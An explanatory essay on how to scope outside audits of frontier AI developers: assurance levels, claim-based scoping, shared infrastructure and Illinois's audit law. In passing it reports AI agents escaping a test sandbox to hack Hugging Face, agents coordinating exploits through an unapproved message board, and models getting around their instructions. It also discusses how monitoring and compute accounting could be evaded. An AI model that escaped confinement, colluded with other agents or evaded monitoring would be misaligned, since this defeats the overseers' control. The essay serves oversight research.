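# What an outside audit of a frontier AI developer must cover when its computers, networks and credentials are shared

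## What is an audit boundary, and why is it hard to draw at an AI developer?

In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and technology, and reports whether its claims are accurate and whether it meets the standards that apply to it. Investors rely on audits of company accounts. Legislators, researchers and some AI companies now also want audits of frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art.

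The audit boundary is the line between the systems an auditor examines and the ones left out, and the auditor has to draw it before the work starts. At a company with one building and its own machines, this might take an afternoon. But a frontier developer may train its models on another company's hardware, use the same sign-on for its most valuable files and its payroll, and give AI agents passwords to systems unrelated to AI. Wherever the auditor draws the line, something outside it can probably affect something inside.

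### Audits, evaluations and verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, verification and auditing. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as how often a model will help a user write malware. (The paper also applies the word to organisations, but it more commonly has the narrower meaning of a test of a model.) Verification confirms one specific claim, such as the amount of computing that a developer reports having used in training. An auditor uses non-public information to evaluate a developer's systems and practices against standards and to verify the developer's claims about safety and security.

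An evaluation of a model barely needs a boundary, because only the model is being tested. When an auditor verifies a claim, the boundary depends on the claim, and even a short claim can involve many systems. To check a figure for training compute, an auditor needs the records of the machines that did the training. To check that nobody outside the security team can copy the model, an auditor needs to examine every system from which anybody could copy it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulators should do much the same. However, it is not obvious where the boundary of a whole company lies.

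### Scope, boundary, criteria and access

People who argue about how far an AI audit should go often confuse four decisions. The audit scope is all the systems, organisations, time periods and claims the auditor agrees to examine. The boundary is the part of the scope that concerns systems. The criteria are what the auditor measures against, which might be a law, an industry standard or the developer's own safety policy. Access is what the auditor may see and do, such as reading logs, interviewing staff, querying the model or inspecting its internals.

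Suppose a developer requires two people to approve every export of a model, and an auditor checks whether staff followed that rule from January to June. The rule is the criterion. The scope is the rule, those six months, and the company plus whichever supplier runs the storage. The boundary includes the storage, the approval tool and the sign-on system that identifies the two approvers, but not the marketing website. The auditor might have access to the approval logs but not to the model itself.

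Auditors ordinarily decide some of this anew for each audit. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of the current international guideline, makes defining "the objectives, scope and criteria" a separate step for each audit. It covers management systems, the procedures by which an organisation runs itself, though ISO (2026) allows auditors to apply the guideline elsewhere if they attend to the special competence needed. For AI companies, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats scope and access to sensitive information as two separate design choices.

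A case from July 2026 shows why access needs to be treated separately from scope. OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Their scope was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and their access was limited because they could not query the main model involved. Removing one of these limits would not have removed the other. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

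Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments that varied the auditor's access while keeping the object of the audit fixed. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor, and varied how deeply these could see into a model, how many queries they could make and how much computing they could use. Seeing the model's internals was decisive when the task was to catch a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Extra queries and computing helped more when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers built by the researchers, so the measured trade-offs between kinds of access should not be applied to a real audit. The simulated auditor also could not have learned, at any depth of access, whether the classifier it was given was the right thing to examine.

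In Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, scope and access increase together. At the lower levels, auditors rely on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the full range of relevant company systems. This is a sensible way to plan effort, but readers still need the report to state scope and access separately, because an auditor can list a system in the scope and then see only a slide about it. If auditors could not examine something they needed to, they should record a scope limitation in the report.

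### A developer's systems, in the order a model meets them

A model starts on a training cluster, which is thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning, many of them Nvidia's GPUs) wired together to work on one job. The chips exchange results at every step, so slow ones hold up the rest. Slow chips matter less when serving a finished model to users, because that work splits into many small jobs that can run separately. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives this as the reason Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs of mixed types, now serves one company's models after proving a poor place to train another's. "Training cluster" therefore describes a machine's current use, and an auditor who works from last year's labels will miss some of the machines now used for training.

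The training job periodically saves the model's weights to a weight store, which in the simplest case is a large and closely guarded file system. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Copies also exist outside the store, because training jobs load the weights to resume after a failure, researchers load them for experiments, and every group of machines that serves the model holds a working copy in memory.

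Engineers submit a workload (any job that runs on a computer or cluster) to the control plane, the software that starts, stops, places and configures workloads. The control plane automatically picks the machines, attaches the storage and gives the job its credentials, the keys or tokens that let it use other systems. Even if the control plane holds no weights, its administrators may be able to launch a job that reads them.

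The build and release pipeline then turns code and weights into something people can use. Engineers may compress the model here, attach the filters that block dangerous requests, add standing instructions and roll the result out to the serving machines. An auditor could easily overlook this pipeline, but a filter that worked in testing gives users no protection if the pipeline ships a version without it.

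Testing happens in evaluation sandboxes, environments meant to confine a model while people find out what it can do. Some belong to the developer and others to outside testing firms, which may reach the model over a network connection. The confinement can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, which began in one of these sandboxes.

Employees may use a model long before the public does, and some models are never released. Brundage and colleagues note that developers might deploy certain dangerous systems only internally, where people testing public products won't find them. A common form of internal deployment is the coding agent, a program in which the model reads files, runs commands and changes code using credentials someone has given it. Development and use then no longer happen in a fixed order, because an agent may be editing the pipeline that will release its successor.

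The public service comes last. It includes the apps, the programming interface through which other companies send queries, and often a fine-tuning service that lets customers train the model further on their own data. Customers bring their own workloads and secrets, which the developer may not be free to show to an auditor.

### Who owns the machines

Some developers rent their computing power from other companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has agreed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Amazon and Google as investors in Anthropic, suppliers of its computing power, and direct rivals, and reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through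 the two of them. A developer in this position depends on another company's staff and machines both to train its models and to deliver them to customers, and an auditor may have only that company's own audits to rely on.

Other developers are part of companies with large businesses outside AI. SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported. In the third quarter SpaceX took in $14.58 billion: $7.56 billion from AI, $5.25 billion from its Starlink satellite internet service and $1.77 billion from its space business, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. An auditor of xAI would want to know whether a rocket engineer's account gives access to any of the AI division's systems, and whether the AI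 division alone or all of SpaceX has agreed to the audit.

SpaceX develops its own AI models and also leases computing capacity to another developer, Anthropic. The two companies share a site, so an audit boundary drawn between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 looks wrong. An auditor might have drawn it there in early May, when reports had Anthropic taking all of Colossus 1 while xAI carried on at Colossus 2, which Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) called "a separate supercomputer". But SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 20 May, put Anthropic's capacity across both sites, with Grok 5 in training at Colossus 2. Tesla Mag, working from the same prospectus, counts about 325,000 GPUs in the lease, along with their storage and networking. About 220,000 of those GPUs are at Colossus 1, which leaves roughly 100,000 at the site where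 SpaceX trains its own model.

The arrangement also keeps changing, so a list of machines drawn up for an audit in spring could be badly out of date by autumn. SpaceX's prospectus priced the arrangement at $1.25 billion a month. By the time Anthropic filed its own prospectus, further agreements had brought the price to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic can leave one contract on 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the other from March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026).

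If Tom's Hardware is right that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve Claude, then working copies of Claude's weights are in the memory of chips owned by a competitor, SpaceX. Anthropic's auditor and SpaceX's auditor would both have reason to inspect those racks, but each could reasonably assume that the other was doing it.

### The example developer

The developer in this example is invented, because real companies change too quickly and disclose too little to serve as a worked example. The developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it. It has twelve systems that an auditor might examine or leave out.

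| | System | What it does | What it shares, and with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rented training cluster of 100,000 accelerators | Trains the frontier model | Another company owns it; L runs on its spare capacity |
| B | 20,000 accelerators in a cloud region | Serves the model to customers | Other tenants of the cloud provider use the same region |
| C | Weight store | Holds saved and finished weights | A and B load weights from it |
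| D | Control plane | Starts, stops, places and configures workloads | Handles L's jobs as well as training jobs |
| E | Build and release pipeline | Turns code and weights into the released product | Takes in code from staff and from the agents on G |
| F | Sign-on system and secrets store | Establishes who is who; holds passwords, keys and tokens | Serves systems across the company, including K |
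| G | Internal coding-agent platform | Lets staff set AI agents to work on company code | Agents act with credentials from F |
| H | Evaluation sandboxes | Confine models during tests | Run models that the developer has not released |
| I | Outside testing firm's environment | Lets the firm run its own tests | Belongs to the firm, which has its own staff and suppliers |
| J | Customers' fine-tuned models, and copies held by customers | Do whatever the customers want | Derive from the frontier model; some are out of the developer's hands |
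| K | Payroll | Pays the staff | Uses the same sign-on as everything else |
| L | Recommendation system | Suggests products to shoppers; unrelated to the frontier model | Runs on A |

Each of the obvious rules for drawing the boundary puts some of these systems on the wrong side. If the audit covers everything the developer owns, it includes payroll but leaves out the cluster that trained the model, because someone else owns it. If the audit covers every place that holds the weights, it includes A, B and C but misses D and F, whose administrators may be able to give themselves access to all three. If the audit follows every connection, it includes D and F, but also payroll, the recommendation system and eventually the cloud provider's other tenants, who haven't agreed to be audited and whose data the developer has no right to show anyone.

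## Which models, deployments and systems can an audit not leave out?

An auditor can start from the whole company and ask the developer to justify each exclusion, or start from one safety claim and include only the systems that could make it false. Both methods are better than choosing systems by ownership, network connection or where the weights are, because both depend on how a system could affect safety. For some claims, the two methods lead to nearly the same list of systems.

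### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues favour starting from the company mainly to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines one part of the company, or a simplified version of it, and treats the result as an answer about the whole. This can happen without anyone lying, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to understand, and a well-documented public product is much easier to understand than a half-finished experiment. The error takes at least four forms.

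A developer has many models at any time, including checkpoints (copies saved during training), preview builds for partners and research models that only staff can use. Portfolio blindness is the mistake of examining the best-behaved of these and generalising from it to the others. OpenAI, for example, took an unreleased model offline because of severe problems during internal use. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the commentator thezvi, describes the underlying problem as a model getting around its instructions and restrictions to finish a task. An auditor could have written an accurate, favourable report on OpenAI's public models at the time without examining this one.

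Even a single model behaves differently depending on its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can call. Configuration drift is the error of testing one arrangement while the company runs another, perhaps because an engineer has since relaxed a filter or switched on a tool. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. But the agents were in a testing environment, so a clean audit of the production guardrails would have been little comfort. Anthropic had a related problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal. (Those environments may have been wrong from the start, in which case nothing drifted,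 but an auditor who relied on the design documents would have made the same mistake.)

Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack through an unapproved shared message board. They had built it out of an internal software repository, as Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports, and used it to pass exploits to one another. A software repository holds no model and would look harmless on an inventory. An auditor who tested one agent alone would also have missed the problem, because that agent would have had no other agents to communicate with.

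The last error, which Brundage and colleagues call boundary mismatch, concerns security. A developer might protect its public service with good authentication, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave the weight store or the research code comparatively exposed. Someone who steals the weights can then run the model without those protections. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier developers that have had AI research stolen. These cases show that thieves target what lies behind the public service, though stealing research secrets is different from stealing weights.

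These cases are a strong argument against auditing only one component, but weaker evidence that every audit must examine everything. Brundage and colleagues don't claim that every audit must. They accept that an audit may concentrate on one domain, provided that other audits of the company cover the rest and each report relates its findings to the company as a whole.

### Three lenses, four levels

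The lead auditor is supposed to combine three lenses to avoid abstraction errors. The models and systems lens covers the models, the filters and instructions around them, and the security that protects them. The computing hardware lens covers how much computing the company has, how secure it is, and which training runs and deployments use it. The governance lens covers who decides what, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners.

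An audit has to cover hardware because even an unannounced training run or internal deployment occupies machines. An auditor has some chance of detecting it through compute accounting, which means reconciling the computing a company controls with records of what ran on it. If the two don't match, either the developer doesn't know what it is running or it is hiding something. Governance affects how far an auditor can trust everything else, because a safety document is weaker evidence if its author's bonus depended on the release date.

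*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides the same scope into model, system and governance levels. It separates the model from the systems around it, which Brundage and colleagues keep together, and puts secure computing and the protection of weights at the system level. The separation helps with planning because the levels differ in cost, disruption to releases and how fast findings go stale. The paper rates model-level audits high on all three, system-level audits medium and governance audits low, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements. A developer that released a major model about every 110 days, the average the paper cites, would release about three more before the next annual model audit, while its access controls might barely change. The three-level plan has no obvious place for the question of what all the machines were doing, so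 an auditor who uses it should add that question.

How much of this an auditor examines depends on which of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit aims for. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Time and cost | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system and the decisions about it | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
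| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All company activities, by presumption | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, with tests of the hardware and of the verification tools | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

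So an audit covers the whole company by default only at AAL-3. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 was not yet feasible but might be in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the example developer, an AAL-1 auditor would examine the model served on B, the settings that E gave it, and some documents about the decision to release it. The auditor might never examine G, where AI agents work on company code.

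### Why internal deployment belongs inside

An audit should cover models that the developer uses internally but has not released. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. An auditor who waits for the release therefore starts after the newest model is already in use. Internal tools may also have broader permissions than the public product, so an agent on G might be able to change things that no customer's copy could.

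Outsiders who test only public products can't fill the gap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found in December 2025 that outside assurance still largely missed the risks of using models internally before release. Testing a finished model may also be too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), says that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

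An auditor doesn't have to evaluate every version of an internal model, which may be impossible because these models change quickly. Maheshwari and colleagues ask for a risk report whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, and they think the report can generally concentrate on the most capable or highest-risk one. The auditor could check that report and examine the controls that apply to every version: who can use an unreleased model, what it can reach, which of its actions the company records, and who reads the alerts. Most of those controls are at the system level, where findings stay current longer.

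### Starting from a claim

In the rival approach, the audit starts from a safety claim. The developer or the auditor writes down the claim, settles what each word means, and lists the ways the claim could be false. The auditor then identifies the systems and people involved in each of those ways and includes them in the scope. Everything else is left out, and the report can explain why. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, centres on claim-based assessments with public reports.

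Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will test several such claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training gave models no incentive for subversion, whether strong tests fail to elicit it, whether models have not attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. To check the claim about training, it needs training data and checkpoints. It does not need unrelated systems such as payroll. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will limit access to the agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

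A claim-based scope can still be large, because a claim about one model can require evidence from months of work. Apollo Research proposes judging whether a model is scheming by examining a whole post-training run, including intermediate checkpoints, training environments, reward signals, and the developer's response to warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a much more modest option called a confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider checks how the developer carried out its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. This is useful, but an outsider who checks only the developer's tests will have trouble noticing any that the developer didn't run.

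This approach gives the auditor a reason to stop, which the company-wide approach lacks. But an auditor can verify every listed claim and still miss one that nobody wrote down. If the developer chooses the claims, portfolio blindness returns when the claims are chosen. thezvi makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's current pilots, saying that none of the assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

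### One claim, twelve systems

Suppose the example developer claims that "no unreleased model runs unmonitored". Here, "unreleased" means any version of the frontier model that the developer hasn't offered to the public; "runs" means produces output anywhere, including during training; and "unmonitored" means that no one would be alerted to dangerous actions. The table compares an AAL-3 audit, which starts from the company, with an audit of this claim alone.

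| | System | Starting from the company | Starting from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rented training cluster | In | In: unreleased checkpoints run here |
| B | Serving machines | In | In: someone could run an unreleased version here |
| C | Weight store | In | In: its logs show who loaded which weights |
| D | Control plane | In | In: an administrator could start a model without its monitor |
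| E | Build and release pipeline | In | In: a change here could remove the monitor |
| F | Sign-on and secrets store | In | In: it supplies the credentials to use C, D and E |
| G | Coding-agent platform | In | In: staff may be using unreleased models here |
| H | Evaluation sandboxes | In | In: they run unreleased models |
| I | Outside testing firm | In, where it handles the developer's models | In, if it tests an unreleased model |
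| J | Customers' models and copies | In | Out, unless a customer has a preview build |
| K | Payroll | In, until the auditor finds no bearing on safety | Out |
| L | Recommendation system | In, at least in the compute accounts | Only the records of its machine time |

Starting from the claim saves the auditor very little work. Only payroll drops out completely, and an auditor who started from the company would probably have dropped it within a week. Surprisingly, L stays in scope even though a shop's shoe recommendations don't matter to AI safety, because a job labelled "recommendations" on A could be an unreleased model and the auditor needs some way to tell.

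Because this claim contains the word "no", one unmonitored model anywhere would refute it, so the auditor needs a complete list of the places where a model could run. By contrast, a claim that the released model refuses to help with nerve agents would mostly involve B and E. Definitions matter nearly as much. If "runs" excluded training, the audit would leave out a large part of A's work, and if "unmonitored" meant only that no log existed, the developer could satisfy the claim with logs that nobody reads. An auditor should settle these meanings before agreeing to the scope, and print them in the report.

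Taken literally, the claim may also be impossible to verify today. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-3 conclusion, compute accounting rules out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and a single copy of a model answering questions would be far below any such size. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch hidden jobs that small, and it doesn't exist yet. An honest auditor could conclude only that no unreleased model ran unmonitored on the machines and dates examined, assuming that the developer's records of its machines are complete.

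A sensible auditor would use both approaches. They would start with a company-wide inventory, choose claims that cover its riskiest parts, and then examine each system as closely as each claim requires. The inventory can be shallow, but without one the auditor can't know which claims are missing.

### Is a broad audit worth having?

Cost is the first objection people raise, but it is the weakest one for the largest developers. Several million dollars a year is a large audit fee, but Anthropic's commitment to Amazon alone averages about $11 billion a year. A broad audit does become expensive if the auditor insists on testing every model in depth. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, notes that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on one cybersecurity benchmark, before counting the engineers' time. The auditor should instead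 test a few models thoroughly and examine the shared controls for the rest. The developer's staff also have to find records and answer questions, and estimates of the auditors' fees may leave out much of the cost of that work.

The shortage of auditors is more serious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, without a settled source of funding. After Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access, Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quoted Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is surely right if those six have to do everything. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists, including security testers and accounting firms, and much system-level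 work needs ordinary IT audit skills, which are far easier to find than expertise in scheming models. Hiring such people helps with D and F but does little for H, where the auditor has to judge whether a sandbox would hold a model that is good at escaping them.

Krell also worries that a small team in a large company will find real problems wherever it has time to look, and that the rest will be "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, makes a related point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026): as an evaluation broadens from a model to a system to many agents, more sources of variance affect the result. But her point applies to tests of behaviour. It is much easier to find out whether the control plane lets an administrator start a model without its monitor, because the auditor can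 try it. Narrowing the scope also doesn't remove the variance from the real system, since Chen and colleagues warn that results at one level may not carry over to another. The better reply to Krell is to state the assurance level and list what nobody examined. A broad audit is still worth having even if that list is long, provided that nobody takes the audit as assurance about the items on it.

Developers fear that evaluators working inside the company could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and an auditor who sees more systems has more to take. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use monitored devices, work on the developer's premises, and divide the audit so that no one person sees everything. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can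 train for them, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe in *Position*. Software that protects both sides' secrets exists, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it together only on small systems outside production.

Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have considered barring a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would worsen the shortage of auditors. A narrower scope wouldn't remove the conflict, because the information a developer most wants to protect can be the same information an auditor needs to judge the risk. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

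## What do current laws and outside reviews cover?

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement doesn't start until January 2028. Until then, outside reviewers examine whatever a developer has agreed to show them. Neither the law nor these agreements list which systems to examine. The law's duties concern models, risks and documents, and the agreements mostly concern models and staff. An auditor has to work out from that wording whether the control plane or the sign-on system is covered.

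### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own promises

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act's audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

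Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. If an AI lab with $50 million in sales belongs to a retailer with $5 billion, the lab needs an audit. But revenue only determines who needs an audit, and Levi and colleagues describe nothing that would bring the retailer's own systems into it, even if the retailer and the lab share a sign-on system.

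Under the Act, the auditor must check whether the developer complied and assess the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. Much of this work concerns the frontier AI framework, a document the developer writes itself. From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must address the capabilities at which a model becomes dangerous, the mitigations for those dangers, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the company makes sure staff carry out the framework. The bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company.

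So the audit's boundary depends partly on how the developer drafts its framework. If the framework sets a definite rule, such as two approvals for every export of weights, the audit covers the systems that enforce it. If it requires only "appropriate access controls", the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and the developer can disagree. A developer that wants a small audit has a reason to be vague. The Act limits this a little by requiring the framework to be public and to address the listed subjects. The duty to assess internal controls limits it more, because an auditor could reasonably argue that nobody can assess the controls on the example developer's weights without examining D and F.

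The phrase "unreleased model weights" can also be read two ways. If it means weights that the developer hasn't published, it includes the copies on B, which serve a model that customers can query but not download. If it means the weights of a model that the public can't use yet, it stops covering the copies on B once the model is released, although a thief would want them just as much afterward. The first reading makes more sense as a security rule, but an auditor should get the developer to agree to it in writing.

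All these duties are tied to catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition gives the auditor a good reason to leave out payroll. It would probably exclude the recommendation system too, even its records of machine time, because none of the duties Levi and colleagues list requires the developer to account for its computing.

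The auditor's right to see evidence is less clear. The bill summary mentions "access, reporting, retention, and publication requirements for audit results", which could refer to the auditor's access to the company or to other people's access to the report. Levi and colleagues describe no power to compel documents, and neither account mentions computing infrastructure, suppliers or shared systems. If the owner of A refused to let the auditor examine how it administers the cluster, the Act as described in these accounts would offer no obvious remedy, and the auditor would have to record a scope limitation. Under the Act, auditors are to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards, including rules for what to do when an auditor can't get evidence, but frontier AI has no settled equivalent.

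The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Redaction could hide which systems the auditor examined and which nobody examined, since a security team would probably want to black out that list.

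A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-2, the moderate level, starts at roughly $1 million, and that one at AAL-3 costs more than $1 million a year. The penalty therefore gives developers little reason to buy a thorough audit rather than a cheap one. If the Illinois audits are thorough, it will have to be because of the auditors' own standards or because developers want a report that people believe.

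### Other laws, codes and pledges

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to use the same core template. Illinois's main addition is the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit requirement with the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, which generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. New York's definitions also differ slightly from Illinois's. Its RAISE Act covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, so a model trained for less could fall under the Illinois law but not New York's. New York also sets its casualty threshold at 100 people.

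According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers G, the coding-agent platform, before any product release. The developer writes the summaries, and an auditor can easily confirm that it sent them on time. But checking their accuracy would require examining how staff use the models, and it isn't clear that a compliance audit goes that far.

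Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal more with who the auditors are than with what they examine. SB 813 as introduced proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register may improve the quality of auditors, but they would still have to decide how to handle a rented cluster.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to naming systems. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to keep a register of all devices and locations that store model weights. At the example developer, this register should list A, B and C. The chapter also asks for background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access, which fairly describes D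 and F. These provisions set security duties for the developer but don't instruct an auditor. The chapter's provisions on outside evaluators concern tests of models, and a signatory can sometimes go without one, for instance if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

Federal policy adds little. Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers, and a federal law could conceivably displace the Illinois audit before the first one takes place. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Guide describes it as a commitment to independent external auditors and notes that this oversight is voluntary. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it has committed to "independent assessments of our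 safety controls". "Safety controls" might mean only the filters on a public product or everything down to the sign-on system, and so far the companies have decided which.

### METR's review of four companies

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses the risk that developers lose control of them. It reviewed four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly capabilities were improving.

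METR calls this exercise entity-based and intends to repeat it periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. But METR uses the term more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues do. The companies gave METR models to test and information to read, and METR's description of this access doesn't mention inspecting clusters, weight stores or sign-on systems. METR also drew on public documents and on a separate exercise in which testers worked inside a company. A review like this can examine a lot in two months, but it depends on the companies giving complete and honest answers about anything it can't test on the models.

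The companies also had a say in what METR published. METR wrote a private report for each of them, they approved the non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage). Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies' willingness to take part again.

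Reviews of single companies worked in much the same way before the autumn. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version over a network connection, along with updated answers to METR's risk questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one section of Anthropic's February risk report, lists a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions among its inputs. In both cases METR worked from material that the developer had supplied. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability, but the scope is still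 one capability of one model.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with the outside evaluator METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment. METR can assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. None of the reports gives an end date or a fixed list of questions.

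Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted. These terms were announced after a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about limits on access.

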